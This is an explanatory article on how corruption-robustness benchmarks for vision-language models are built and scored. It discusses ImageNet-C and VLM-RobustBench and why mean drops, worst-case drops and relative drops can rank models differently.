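# Measuring worst-case and severity-specific failures in robustness benchmarks of instruction-tuned models

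## What a corruption benchmark measures

A corruption benchmark tests how well a machine-learning model handles damaged input. Researchers take a set of questions with known answers and damage the input in a controlled way, such as by blurring a photograph, adding noise to it, resizing it, or misspelling words in the question. They then count how many more answers the model gets wrong than it did with the original input. The damage is the kind that cheap cameras, image compression and hurried typing produce every day. These tests were first used on programs that sort photographs into categories. Researchers now also use them on models that answer questions in words, where the results are harder to interpret.

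Most of these newer models are vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and reply in text. Developers first train such a model on a very large body of text and images, then train it further on requests and good replies so that it does what a user asks. The result is an instruction-tuned model, and its name usually includes "Instruct", "Chat" or "it". A checkpoint is one fixed set of trained weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct, with about eight billion weights, is one checkpoint, and the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B Instruct is another. Training the 8B model for one more week would produce a third. A benchmark result applies to the checkpoint tested and may not hold for others in the same family.

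### Corruptions and attacks

A corruption is a change to the input that no attacker chose and that should leave the right answer as it was. Snow on the lens is a corruption. So is heavy JPEG compression, since a blocky photograph of a frog is still a photograph of a frog. An attack also leaves the right answer alone, but somebody has searched for the small distortion that makes this particular model fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the difference into two formulas:

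$$\text{corruption robustness} = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[P(f(c(x))=y)\big]$$

$$\text{adversarial robustness} = \min_{\|\delta\|_p<b} P(f(x+\delta)=y)$$

In both formulas, *f* is the model, *x* an image and *y* its right label. The first averages the model's accuracy over corruptions *c* drawn from a set *C*, ideally as often as each occurs in the world. The second is the model's lowest accuracy under any distortion *δ* smaller than some budget *b*.

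A network can have one kind of robustness without the other. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes ?* (2019) cites earlier proofs that a network can be robust to random noise and still be vulnerable to attack. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a network trained with Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence that other researchers had already broken, and found that its answers changed 41% less often, in relative terms, under small everyday perturbations.

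The phrase "worst case" is therefore ambiguous. In work on attacks, it means the worst an attacker could do within the budget. In a corruption benchmark, the worst-case drop is the largest loss of accuracy over a predefined list of settings, so it excludes any kind of corruption not on the list.

### ImageNet-C and its successors

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C, the test that most later ones copy. It applies 15 types of corruption to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection that classifiers sort into 1,000 categories. The types fall into four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital), and each is applied at five levels of severity, or strength, for 75 settings in all. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted the levels to range from "negligible to pulverizing" because a corruption that is harmless at one strength can be ruinous at another. Where they could, they also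 varied the corruption from image to image, so that the fog, for example, differs between photographs.

The mean Corruption Error combines the 75 error rates into one number by comparing a model's errors with those of AlexNet, an older network used as the baseline. Scores improved from 100 for AlexNet to 76.7 for the later ResNet-50, but most of that gain came from better overall accuracy. The amount of accuracy that classifiers lost when images were corrupted had barely changed.

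The design depends partly on nobody training on the test corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers to disclose any such training and supplied four extra corruption types for tuning, which is why later papers often count 19 types. Outsiders can hardly check whether a vision-language model trained on images from all over the web has seen the test corruptions.

The other condition is that the right answer can still be worked out from the corrupted input, which is sometimes not the case at the highest severity. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal image representations, leaves out severity level 5 of ImageNet-C because the corruption often hides the object completely. Failing on such an image does not show a weakness in the model, since a person would fail too.

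From about 2024 the design spread quickly to question answering. Ishmam, Tashdeed and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)*, produced 213,000 altered images and asked several models questions about them, including multimodal language models with no special training for the task. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *R-Bench*, tried to reflect real use more closely by modelling the whole chain of damage that begins when a user takes the picture. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models on 19 corruption types at five levels, and examined the probabilities a model gives each option as well as its chosen answer. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) places its tests in the same tradition, rather than in work on attacks,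 and applies one fixed protocol of grouped corruptions across many existing question sets.

Accuracy on corrupted images means something different for a vision-language model than for an ImageNet classifier. The classifier receives only the image, so if the image is blank, a guess among 1,000 categories is right one time in a thousand. A vision-language model also receives the question and usually a list of options, which are often enough for a good guess. Its accuracy under severe corruption therefore tends to level off well above zero.

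### The design of VLM-RobustBench

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applies many more corruptions than ImageNet-C, and its tables are detailed enough for a reader to redo much of the arithmetic. It uses 42 graded corruptions, each at three severity levels (low, mid and high), and 7 transforms that are either on or off. Each corruption at one severity level counts as a setting, as does each on/off transform, which gives 42 × 3 + 7 = 133 settings.

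| Group | Number | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 5 | Gaussian, motion, defocus, glass, zoom |
| Noise | 4 | Gaussian, shot, speckle, salt-and-pepper |
| Weather | 5 | fog, frost, snow, rain, spatter |
| Digital | 2 | JPEG compression, pixelation |
| Geometric | 5 | rotation, shear, affine, perspective, elastic |
| Occlusion | 3 | centre, random, grid mask |
| Colour and tone | 10 | brightness, contrast, saturation and gamma (each up and down), hue shift, colour jitter |
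| Resolution | 5 | downsampling, upsampling, sharpening, posterising, solarising |
| Specific to vision-language models | 3 | text overlay, watermark, border |
| On/off | 7 | greyscale, colour inversion, equalisation, autocontrast, channel swap, horizontal flip, vertical flip |

A few of these corruptions repeatedly produce some of the worst results. Glass blur imitates a view through frosted glass. An elastic transform stretches and squeezes small regions of the image. Upsampling enlarges the image by a factor of 1.5, 3 or 6 and fills in the new pixels by interpolation. Saxena and colleagues set their own strengths for the corruption types that were already in ImageNet-C.

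The questions come from two existing multiple-choice sets. MMBench covers everyday perception and reasoning, and most of its questions can't be answered without the picture. MMMU-Pro has professional and university-level questions from 30 subjects, with ten options each. To keep the work manageable, Saxena and colleagues sampled 20% of each set and kept the same mix of categories. This gave them 869 of the 4,329 questions in MMBench and 532 of the 2,658 in MMMU-Pro.

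The published percentages fit smaller question counts than the 869 sampled from MMBench and the 532 sampled from MMMU-Pro. For instance, the strongest elastic transform lowers Gemma-3-12B's MMBench score by 23.45 points. That matches a loss of 200 questions out of 853, whereas 203 out of 869 would give 23.36 and 204 would give 23.48. On MMMU-Pro, a clean score of 31.5% matches 102 out of 324, and no whole number out of 532 produces it. Presumably some sampled questions were never scored. With 324 questions, each MMMU-Pro question is worth 0.31 points instead of 0.19, which matters to anyone checking the tables.

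Nine instruction-tuned checkpoints from four families make up the main comparison:

- Qwen3-VL at 4B, 8B and 30B (the last uses only 3 billion of its weights at a time)
- InternVL3.5 at 4B, 8B and 14B
- Molmo2 at 4B and 8B
- Gemma-3-12B-it

Saxena and colleagues separately report two more checkpoints, the "thinking" versions of Qwen3-VL-4B and 8B, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. It would be unwise to combine them with the other nine, because the thinking 8B model scores 50.0% on undamaged MMMU-Pro questions, compared with 35.2% for the instruction-tuned 8B model, and it picks its words partly at random, while the other nine always pick the most likely next word. The figures for nine checkpoints come from the March 2026 version of *VLM-RobustBench*. The ICML 2026 version expands the set to 15 models from five families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini.

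Only the image changes from setting to setting. The prompt tells the model to reply with only the letter of the correct option, and a reply counts as right if that letter matches the answer key. Random damage is generated from a fixed seed (the starting number of a random-number generator) for each question, so the noise differs between photographs, but every checkpoint receives the same damaged photograph. This is a strength when comparing two checkpoints.

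Some transforms can change the right answer to a question, but the answer key stays fixed. Mirroring a photograph swaps left and right, so if a question asks which side of the plate the cup is on, the answer scored as correct is now wrong. Colour inversion does the same to a question about the colour of a car. On average over the nine checkpoints, horizontal flips lowered MMBench scores by 6.9 points, colour inversion by 10.1 and vertical flips by 10.3. Saxena and colleagues take the drop from vertical flips as a sign that the models rely on upright images. That may well be right, but an unknown share of all three losses could come from questions whose right answer changed.

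### From a grid of answers to a drop

The raw results form a grid indexed by checkpoint, corruption type, severity level and question. Each cell records whether one answer was right or wrong. MMBench alone has 9 × 133 × 853 cells, a little over a million, and every published score summarizes them in fewer numbers.

The first squeeze is over questions. Clean accuracy is the share of questions that a checkpoint answers correctly on undamaged inputs, and a setting's accuracy is the same share with that setting's damage applied. The drop is the first minus the second:

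$$\text{drop} = \text{clean accuracy} - \text{accuracy in the setting}$$

Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct has a clean accuracy of 90.2% on MMBench, which falls to 60.0% when the images are upsampled at the highest level. The drop is 30.2 percentage points, which means the model lost about a third of its correct answers. Small negative drops, where a model does better on the damaged images, are common in the tables.

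The same checkpoint still gets 42.0% on MMBench when Saxena and colleagues take the image away entirely. That is its floor, the accuracy it keeps when the damaged input carries no information. The distance from clean accuracy down to the floor, 48.2 points here, is the visual gain, or what the model owes to seeing the picture. On MMMU-Pro the same model starts at 35.2% and has a floor of 23.8%, more than twice what blind guessing among ten options would yield. Only 11.4 points separate its normal performance from its performance with no picture at all. Even a corruption that wiped out everything in the image would look mild on MMMU-Pro if one saw only the drop. (A misleading image can be worse than none, so accuracy can also sink below the floor.)

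### Damage to the text

*Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models against Common Corruptions* (2024) names typos, deleted words and stray spaces as the text counterparts of noise and blur in images. Two other kinds of text corruption have no close equivalent in images. One is an instruction reworded without changing its meaning. Sterz, Pfeiffer and Vulić built *DARE*, a multiple-choice set, around the worry that vision-language models may be very brittle to small changes of this sort. The other is irrelevant context, such as a true but useless sentence before the question.

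It is harder to keep the right answer unchanged when corrupting text than when corrupting images, because losing a single "not" can reverse a question. When a test changes both the question and the image, and the image itself contains writing, it is unclear whether an error comes from the edited question or from misreading the image. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), which edits both, excludes datasets with such images for that reason.

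Robustness to corruption in one type of input does not ensure robustness to corruption in another. *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning* (2026) tested models on a question-answering set with either the images or the text corrupted at five levels. Its training method tended to make models more robust to corrupted images, and mild image corruption sometimes even improved their scores, but the same models struggled with corrupted text.

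### Two meanings of severity and three kinds of tail

In a corruption benchmark, "severity" describes how strongly the input is altered, such as how much it is blurred or how coarse its pixels are. In medicine, accident reports and most discussions of AI safety, the word describes the consequence. A more severe corruption can have a smaller effect on the score. On MMBench, high-severity JPEG compression lowers the Qwen3-VL family's score by 0.31 points on average, while low-severity glass blur lowers it by 6.96. Neither drop measures how serious the errors are, since a misread dose on a medicine label and a misnamed dog breed each count as one wrong answer. VLM-RobustBench likewise labels any drop of more than 10 percentage points "catastrophic", whatever the questions were about.

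A "tail" is the few worst outcomes in a distribution, and a benchmark contains several distributions, so the term is ambiguous unless the distribution is specified. VLM-RobustBench mainly describes the tail over settings, meaning the largest of the 133 drops for one checkpoint. For Qwen3-VL-8B on MMBench, the largest drops are 30.2 points under strong upsampling and 27.0 points under the strong elastic transform, while about three quarters of the 42 low-severity settings cause drops of a point or less.

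The tail can also be measured over questions. Models fail some questions under many kinds of damage and others under none, so a model with a small average loss may still be unreliable for a user who asks only the fragile kind. Scores on MMBench's questions about image style fall by 5.30 points on average across settings and models, the most of any category.

The tail over repeated runs comes from randomness in the corruption. Gaussian noise applied twice at the same strength can alter different pixels and change different answers. Measuring how bad an unlucky run can be requires repeating the setting with new seeds, as SwordBench does five times for two kinds of noise. Saxena and colleagues drew each corruption once per image. Their fixed seeds make the result exactly reproducible, but a single draw cannot show how much the result would vary with other seeds.

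## Why an average can hide a large failure

Qwen3-VL-4B and Molmo2-8B both answer 88.4% of MMBench questions correctly when the images are undamaged. Over the 133 settings of VLM-RobustBench, Qwen loses about 1.9 percentage points on average and Molmo about 2.1. But under the strongest upsampling, which enlarges each image sixfold, Qwen loses 26.3 points and Molmo 33.9. Someone comparing only the averages would probably consider the models equally good and choose the smaller one because it costs less to run.

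Saxena and colleagues do not report the two mean drops, but readers can calculate them from the main results table, which lists each checkpoint's visual gain and its mean relative corruption error (the average drop as a percentage of that gain). Qwen3-VL-4B loses an average of 3.9% of its 48.2-point gain, or about 1.9 points, and Molmo2-8B loses 4.4% of its 48.4-point gain, or about 2.1 points.

| MMBench | Qwen3-VL-4B | Molmo2-8B |
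|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| Mean drop over 133 settings (points) | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Mean Corruption Error (Gemma-3-12B = 100) | 77.5 | 78.2 |
| Low-severity settings that cost a point or less | 37 of 42 | 38 of 42 |
| Settings that cost more than 10 points | 3 | 3 |
| Drop under mid upsampling (points) | 13.1 | 18.9 |
| Drop under high upsampling (points) | 26.3 | 33.9 |
| Drop under high elastic transform (points) | 25.8 | 25.6 |

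The two models' means differ by about a quarter of a point, but under high upsampling the models are 7.6 points apart. Each setting counts for only 1/133 of the mean, so that gap changes the difference between the means by less than 0.06 points.

Most of the other summaries don't show the gap either. The two models nearly tie on mean Corruption Error, and Molmo2-8B looks slightly better at low severity. Each model has three catastrophic drops, in the same three settings, so counting them doesn't separate the models either. The gap appears only in the size of the upsampling drops.

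### What each averaging step loses

A benchmark mean combines several averages, over corruption types, severity levels and sometimes checkpoints. A large drop can disappear at any of these steps. (Even the drop in a single setting is a net figure, since newly right answers offset newly wrong ones. Sui and colleagues found that mild corruption can raise accuracy while the probabilities behind the answers get worse.)

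At high severity, the nine checkpoints lose an average of about 4.5 points on MMBench across the 42 graded corruption types. Upsampling lowers their scores by 30.7 points and the elastic transform by 25.3. These two types cause nearly 30% of the total loss at that level, and without them the average loss would be about 3.4 points. High-severity JPEG compression, by contrast, lowers the InternVL3.5 family's score by 0.63 points.

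Averaging over severity levels can make two quite different weaknesses look alike, as the Qwen3-VL family's drops on MMBench show:

| Corruption | Low | Mid | High | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 6.96 | 5.59 | 4.10 | 5.55 |
| Zoom blur | 0.55 | 4.65 | 10.94 | 5.38 |
| Elastic transform | 0.78 | 6.02 | 25.32 | 10.71 |

Glass blur and zoom blur cause almost the same average drop, but zoom blur has little effect until it is strong, while glass blur does the most damage at its mildest level. That difference matters to a team whose users send slightly distorted pictures. The elastic transform's average drop of 10.71 is far from its drop at any of the three severity levels.

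Averaging over checkpoints loses information about individual models. Saxena and colleagues report that low-severity glass blur lowers scores by 8.1 points on average, but the loss ranges from 5.6 points for Qwen3-VL-30B to 10.7 for both Gemma-3-12B and InternVL3.5-4B. (The nine separate values average 8.3, and rounding can't explain the difference.) By the benchmark's 10-point threshold, the setting is catastrophic for those two checkpoints but not for the other seven. The models differ more clearly under high-severity shot noise, the grain of a photograph taken in poor light. Gemma loses 12.9 points and the InternVL3.5 family 12.4, while Molmo2 loses only 5.6 and Qwen3-VL 5.1. The average loss over the nine checkpoints, about 8.5 points, is a poor guide to any of them.

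One can also count large drops instead of averaging them. On MMBench, nine checkpoints tested in 133 settings give 1,197 checkpoint-setting pairs. The checkpoint loses more than 10 points in 58 pairs (4.8%) and one point or less in 589, almost half. Of the 58 catastrophic drops, 2 occur at low severity, 9 at mid and 38 at high, and the on/off transforms cause the other 9.

Mid upsampling, high upsampling and the high elastic transform account for 27 of the 58 catastrophic drops, because each caused drops of more than 10 points in all nine checkpoints. The other 31 are unevenly distributed. InternVL3.5-4B has 11 catastrophic drops in total, while Qwen3-VL-4B and the two Molmo2 models have 3 each. On MMMU-Pro, where the visual gain averages only 11.9 points, the pooled count of catastrophic drops is 9 of 1,197.

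### Harmless settings dilute the mean

Suppose someone adds 133 harmless settings to the benchmark, such as changes in brightness too slight to notice, and no model loses anything in them. Molmo2-8B's mean drop falls from 2.1 points to about 1.1. Its severe-failure rate, the share of settings that cost it more than a tenth of its clean accuracy, falls from 6 in 133 to 6 in 266, or from 4.5% to 2.3%. The model is the same as before and still loses 33.9 points under high upsampling. In general, adding *M* harmless settings to *N* existing ones gives

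$$\text{new mean} = \frac{N}{N+M}\times\text{old mean}$$

and the same factor shrinks any rate that has the number of settings as its denominator. The worst-case drop does not move.

The choice of corruptions sets the weights in a benchmark's average, even when nobody pads the list on purpose. In VLM-RobustBench, 10 of the 49 corruption types change colour or tone, while only one is upsampling. Some types are very similar. The benchmark darkens images both by lowering brightness and by raising gamma (a setting that mostly shifts the middle tones). Its affine transform rotates images by the same 5, 15 and 30 degrees as its rotation type, with some scaling added. Saxena and colleagues could just as reasonably have included three upsampling types, one for each common interpolation method, which would have worsened every model's mean.

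Even with a fixed list of transforms, the average depends on whether each setting or each type counts equally. The seven on/off transforms carry 5% of the weight when settings count equally and 14% when types do. Switching from settings to types raises the average loss over the nine checkpoints from 5.4% to 6.0% of visual gain, with no change in any answer. Saxena and colleagues use both schemes, averaging the relative corruption error over settings and the mean Corruption Error over types.

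When two models are this close, their ranking can depend on how much each group of corruptions counts in the average. On mean Corruption Error, where lower is better, Qwen3-VL-4B beats Molmo2-8B in the resolution group (76.8 to 81.9) and the digital group (73.4 to 77.4). Molmo2-8B does better on weather (76.9 to 79.1) and on the on/off transforms (79.6 to 81.9). A benchmark with more kinds of weather and fewer kinds of resizing would have ranked Molmo2-8B first.

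Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, developed a score for this kind of double counting. They trained copies of one image classifier, each on images with a different corruption, and measured how much training on one corruption improved robustness to another. If training on Gaussian noise also makes a network robust to shot noise, and vice versa, the two corruptions overlap, and a benchmark that includes both partly counts the same robustness twice. The score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a corruption paired with itself.

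In ImageNet-C, the three noises, four blurs and pixelation overlapped most. Those eight make up more than half of its 15 corruption types, so a network that resists them does well on the whole benchmark. Laugros and colleagues then examined four published models known for robustness. The models' improvement in mean error over a standard ResNet-50 came disproportionately from the overlapping types. Their corruption errors were 10 to 22 points lower on those eight but only 5 to 10 points lower on the other seven. Three of the four models did worse than the standard network on two new corruptions that overlapped with nothing in ImageNet-C, a coloured border and a square covering part of the picture.

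These classifiers predate the current generation of models. Laugros and colleagues had to train thirty small networks over two weeks, and repeating this with vision-language models of several billion weights would take far more computation. They also assume that resistance to several kinds of blur is worth no more than resistance to changes in lighting. That seems a sensible default, but whether a list is balanced depends on who will use the result, and a company whose cameras shake all day could reasonably give blur more weight.

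### The argument against the mean

The disagreement is easier to follow with the average written out. If a share *w* of a user's images arrives in setting *s*, and the model's drop there is *d*, then

$$\text{expected drop} = \sum_s w_s\, d_s$$

The benchmark mean equals this sum when every share is 1/133. The case against using it depends on three premises, some better supported than others.

**Users do not meet the settings in equal shares.** In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) on several aspects of reliability. They weight these aspects equally "by default" but say that other uses may call for other weights. Unequal shares alone do not make the mean too optimistic, however. In use, a sixfold enlargement may well be rarer than one image in 133, and the mean leaves out undamaged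 images. If only one image in ten were damaged, with the settings in the same proportions as in the benchmark, Molmo2-8B's expected drop would be 0.2 points instead of 2.1.

A resizing step can affect every image a product processes, whereas snow appears in only some photographs. Saxena and colleagues likewise say that a few transformations, such as resampling in a preprocessing pipeline, often account for most of the risk.

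Such steps are common. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of a scanned A4 page of 1,075 × 1,520 pixels, which its service shrinks to 924 × 1,307 to stay within a size limit. OpenAI's resizing rules depend on the model and on the level of detail a developer selects, so the same photograph can reach two models at different sizes. Part of the image the user sends never reaches the model. *Know When to Zoom* (2026) examines how this affects small print and other fine detail, and reports that models differ in how often they then give confident wrong answers.

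Small differences in software can also matter. *SysNoise* (2023) found that accuracy fell when a deployed system decoded images with different tools from those used in training. It also lists resizing as a source of mismatch, because two software packages may implement the same interpolation method differently. For some vision-language models, changing an image's height or width by one pixel can change the number of tiles or visual tokens (the pieces in which the model receives the image). *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (2026) tests this with pairs of images that differ by one such pixel.

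The size of the resulting loss is harder to establish. Anthropic's example shrinks the page to 86% of its width. In VLM-RobustBench, even a reduction to 75% was not among the five worst low-severity corruptions for any checkpoint on MMBench, although that comparison included no Claude model. The large losses came from enlarging images. *Know When to Zoom* provides some independent support for them, citing earlier work in which enlarging or padding an image without changing its content lowered the accuracy of open models. For *Can't Find Waldo* (2026), people checked a sample of padded and resized images and found that resizing sometimes added mild blur but rarely changed anything the task depended on. However, Saxena and colleagues specify their upsampling only by its scale, so a company can't tell from the published description whether its own resizing code does the same thing.

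A medical imaging study shows how one step can harm a whole product. In *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*, Gao, Hart and Sullivan (2026) took a small network trained to outline the fetal head in hospital ultrasound scans and ran it on images from a $1,350 handheld probe. The probe's images are taller than they are wide, but the network was built for wide images. Squeezing the images into that shape compressed the head about 2.3 times along one axis, and the measured circumference was off by 49.45 mm on average, in a study where the average head measured 312 mm around. A procedure that kept the proportions, located the head and then cropped around it reduced the error to 16.12 mm.

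The hospital benchmark could not have exposed the problem because its images already had the right proportions, so squeezing them and resizing them proportionally were the same computation. Gao and colleagues had only 18 usable cases, and their network measures outlines and cannot answer questions. But the example shows that a setting with no weight in a benchmark can apply to every case in a clinic.

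**Harm can grow faster than the drop in score.** If one model loses 3 points in each of ten settings and another loses 30 points in one setting and none in the rest, their average losses are equal. But if harm grows with the square of the drop, the second model does ten times as much harm. Harm grows in roughly this way wherever people catch a model's mistakes. A nurse who checks doubtful readings can handle three extra errors in a hundred, but thirty would overwhelm her, and she would miss many of them.

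Whether harm grows this way depends on the product, and a benchmark that counts each wrong answer once can't show whether it does. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because of this concern. They give the example of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. Averaging its safety with other qualities would make the agent look fine.

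Their separate safety score is still a kind of average, since it multiplies the chance of breaking a rule by the expected seriousness of the breach. A breach of low seriousness counts as 0.25 and one of high seriousness as 1. An agent that commits a serious breach in 1% of its tasks therefore gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits a minor breach in 4%. That is fair if a serious breach is four times as bad as a minor one, but four seems far too low if the serious breach is deleting a database. Averaging is harmless here if the weights are right, but the right weights are hard to find.

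### When the mean is the right measure

Equal shares are artificial, so the best defence of the mean uses shares that match actual use. If each wrong answer also does about the same harm wherever it occurs, the weighted mean drop is directly proportional to the extra harm, and no other summary of the drops can improve on it. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) similarly defends the mean success rate of agents as a central measure of practical performance, while conceding that it leaves out how consistently an agent solves a given task.

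Under those conditions, choosing by the worst drop can be a mistake, as in an example from VLM-RobustBench. Qwen3-VL-30B has a larger worst drop than Qwen3-VL-4B (29.4 points against 26.3), but also higher clean accuracy and a slightly smaller mean drop. Its accuracy averages about 89.0% over all 133 settings, compared with 86.5% for the smaller model. Under high upsampling, the worst setting for both, the smaller model scores 62.1% and the larger one 61.3%. Choosing the smaller model for its smaller worst drop would therefore lose 2.5 points on average to gain 0.8 in one setting. That would be a poor trade for most products, though it could be sensible for one that enlarges all its images.

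A large photo-tagging service comes close to meeting both conditions. It receives pictures from millions of unrelated cameras, it can sample its own traffic to estimate how often each kind of damage occurs, and one wrong tag is about as annoying as another. It should use a mean that weights each setting by its estimated frequency instead of by 1/133. The published equal-weight mean is a rough substitute at best, because nobody chose the 133 settings in proportion to how often they occur.

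Without an estimate of the shares, the worst-case drop at least gives a limit. Whatever mix of the listed settings a user meets, the expected drop can't exceed the largest single drop:

$$\sum_s w_s\, d_s \le \max_s d_s$$

That limit is 26.3 points for Qwen3-VL-4B and 33.9 for Molmo2-8B. It is very loose for anyone with varied images, and it covers only the types of damage on the list. A company that puts every image through the same software can get a better estimate than either summary by running that software on the test questions and measuring the drop. If the software enlarges every picture threefold the way VLM-RobustBench does, the drops to compare are 13.1 points for Qwen3-VL-4B and 18.9 for Molmo2-8B.

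## Measuring the drop, and what to divide it by

Qwen3-VL-4B and Molmo2-8B are easy to compare on MMBench because both start at 88.4% accuracy. Most pairs of models start from different accuracies, and comparing their drops in percentage points can then favour the weaker model. Researchers have tried to correct for this by dividing the drop by the model's clean accuracy, dividing it by the accuracy the model gains from seeing the image, or comparing the model's errors with those of a reference model. The choice of correction can reverse a ranking, as it does for the nine checkpoints on MMMU-Pro, the harder question set in VLM-RobustBench.

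| MMMU-Pro | Clean accuracy (%) | Visual gain (points) | Worst drop (points) | Worst drop, % of clean accuracy | Worst drop, % of visual gain | Mean relative corruption error (%) | Mean Corruption Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 31.5 | 7.1 | 7.4 | 23 | 104 | -6.8 | 98.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 35.2 | 11.4 | 9.0 | 26 | 79 | 4.7 | 95.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 40.7 | 17.0 | 14.5 | 36 | 85 | 12.1 | 89.0 |
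| InternVL3.5-4B | 37.3 | 12.3 | 11.1 | 30 | 90 | 11.6 | 93.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 41.0 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 30 | 87 | 16.5 | 89.1 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 42.0 | 15.1 | 9.6 | 23 | 64 | 5.2 | 85.0 |
| Molmo2-4B | 31.8 | 12.0 | 5.6 | 18 | 47 | 4.9 | 100.0 |
| Molmo2-8B | 31.2 | 7.4 | 5.6 | 18 | 76 | 1.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 33.0 | 10.8 | 9.9 | 30 | 92 | 24.2 | 101.1 |

Lower is better in the last five columns. Saxena and colleagues report all of these figures except the two percentages for the worst drop, which are calculated from the reported figures by division. Elsewhere they give Qwen3-VL-30B's worst drop as 13.9, which wouldn't change its rank in any column. Qwen3-VL-4B has the best mean relative corruption error of the nine models but the largest worst drop as a share of visual gain. Qwen3-VL-30B has the second-best mean corruption error but the largest worst drop in points.

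### The absolute drop and the floor

The absolute drop gives the number of extra wrong answers per hundred questions, which is often what a user cares about. But a model can lose only what it has. Unless the damaged image misleads the model, its drop in a setting *s* can't exceed its visual gain, the distance from clean accuracy down to the floor *A*₀:

$$\text{drop}_s = A_{\text{clean}} - A_s \le A_{\text{clean}} - A_0$$

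This limit averages 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro.

The two Molmo2 models have the smallest worst-case drop of the nine on MMMU-Pro, 5.6 points, but they get only about 31% right with undamaged images. InternVL3.5-14B loses 9.6 points in its worst setting and still gets 32.4% right, which is more than either Molmo2 model gets with undamaged images. Choosing Molmo2 for its small drop would therefore be a mistake for anyone who wants the most right answers from bad photographs.

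Low starting accuracy can also limit the measured drop on text benchmarks. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models on existing questions altered with typos, odd capitalization and paraphrases. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, Flan-T5-XXL answered 13% correctly both before and after the changes, while Mixtral-Instruct fell from 39% to 36%. Ackerman and colleagues describe Flan-T5-XXL as the most robust model, though its accuracy on PopQA had little room to fall. It also slipped only from 92% to 91% on the yes/no questions of BoolQ, so low starting accuracy doesn't fully explain its small drops.

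Weaker models sometimes lose more accuracy than stronger ones. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested classifiers on ImageNet, the smaller CIFAR-10, and newly collected photographs of the same kinds of things. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10, so the better models had smaller drops. This comparison used new photographs rather than corrupted ones. But ImageNet's accuracy floor is close to zero, too low to limit any model's drop and hide the better models' advantage.

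### Dividing by clean accuracy

The relative drop is the share of a model's correct answers that it loses:

$$\text{relative drop}_s = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_s}{A_{\text{clean}}} = 1 - \frac{A_s}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

Qwen3-VL-8B's 30.2-point drop from 90.2% is a relative drop of 33%. The severe-failure rate uses the same ratio.

Researchers who test language models usually call this ratio the performance drop rate, a name that comes from *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark first released as PromptBench. They used attack algorithms to damage the instruction given to a model, for instance by swapping words for near-synonyms, and ran the damaged instructions on 13 datasets. Most of these datasets use accuracy, but the translation sets use BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Because a five-point loss in BLEU is not equivalent to a five-point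 loss in accuracy, Zhu and colleagues divided each loss by the clean score to put them on one scale. Word swaps lowered the models' scores by about a third on average, though the figure is 39% in the paper's introduction and 33% in its results section. Adding irrelevant text to the end of the instruction lowered scores by only 11 or 12%.

*Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025) still uses this ratio to compare ways of protecting a model against damaged instructions. The ratio is fairly safe there because the protected and unprotected versions score almost the same on clean instructions. The denominators are therefore nearly equal, and the ratio gives the same ranking as the plain drop.

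Comparisons between models with different clean accuracy are riskier. *Robust Onion* (2026), a study of object detectors (models that find and label objects in images), uses one minus the relative drop and describes it as independent of absolute performance. But it also finds that the detectors' scores on this measure are linearly related to their accuracy. More accurate detectors may in fact be more robust, but dividing by clean accuracy hasn't removed the relationship.

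At the other extreme, an untrained network that answers at random gets a perfect score, because it is equally accurate on clean and damaged images and its relative drop is therefore zero. *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* (2020) points this out and so compares robustness scores only between networks with similar clean accuracy. This sensible rule would exclude most pairs in the MMMU-Pro table.

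The formula assumes that a model gets no answers right when its input is useless. That is nearly true for object detectors, whose accuracy in *Robust Onion* came close to zero under the heaviest noise. It is false for two-option questions, where random guessing is right half the time. A model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 50% on such questions has lost its whole advantage over guessing, but its relative drop is only 44%.

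Small denominators cause a different problem. A relative drop can't exceed 1, but it has no lower limit. A model that scores 2% with the clean instruction and 30% with the damaged one has a relative drop of −14, which can outweigh a dozen complete failures in an average. This may have happened when Zhu and colleagues took damaged instructions they had found with one model and tried them on another. For instructions from T5-large tried on Vicuna, the average relative drop for one attack was −1.39, with a standard deviation of 5.67. Zhu and colleagues interpreted a similar negative average as an unexpected improvement in Vicuna. A few near-zero clean scores would produce the same numbers, and the large standard deviation makes this explanation more likely.

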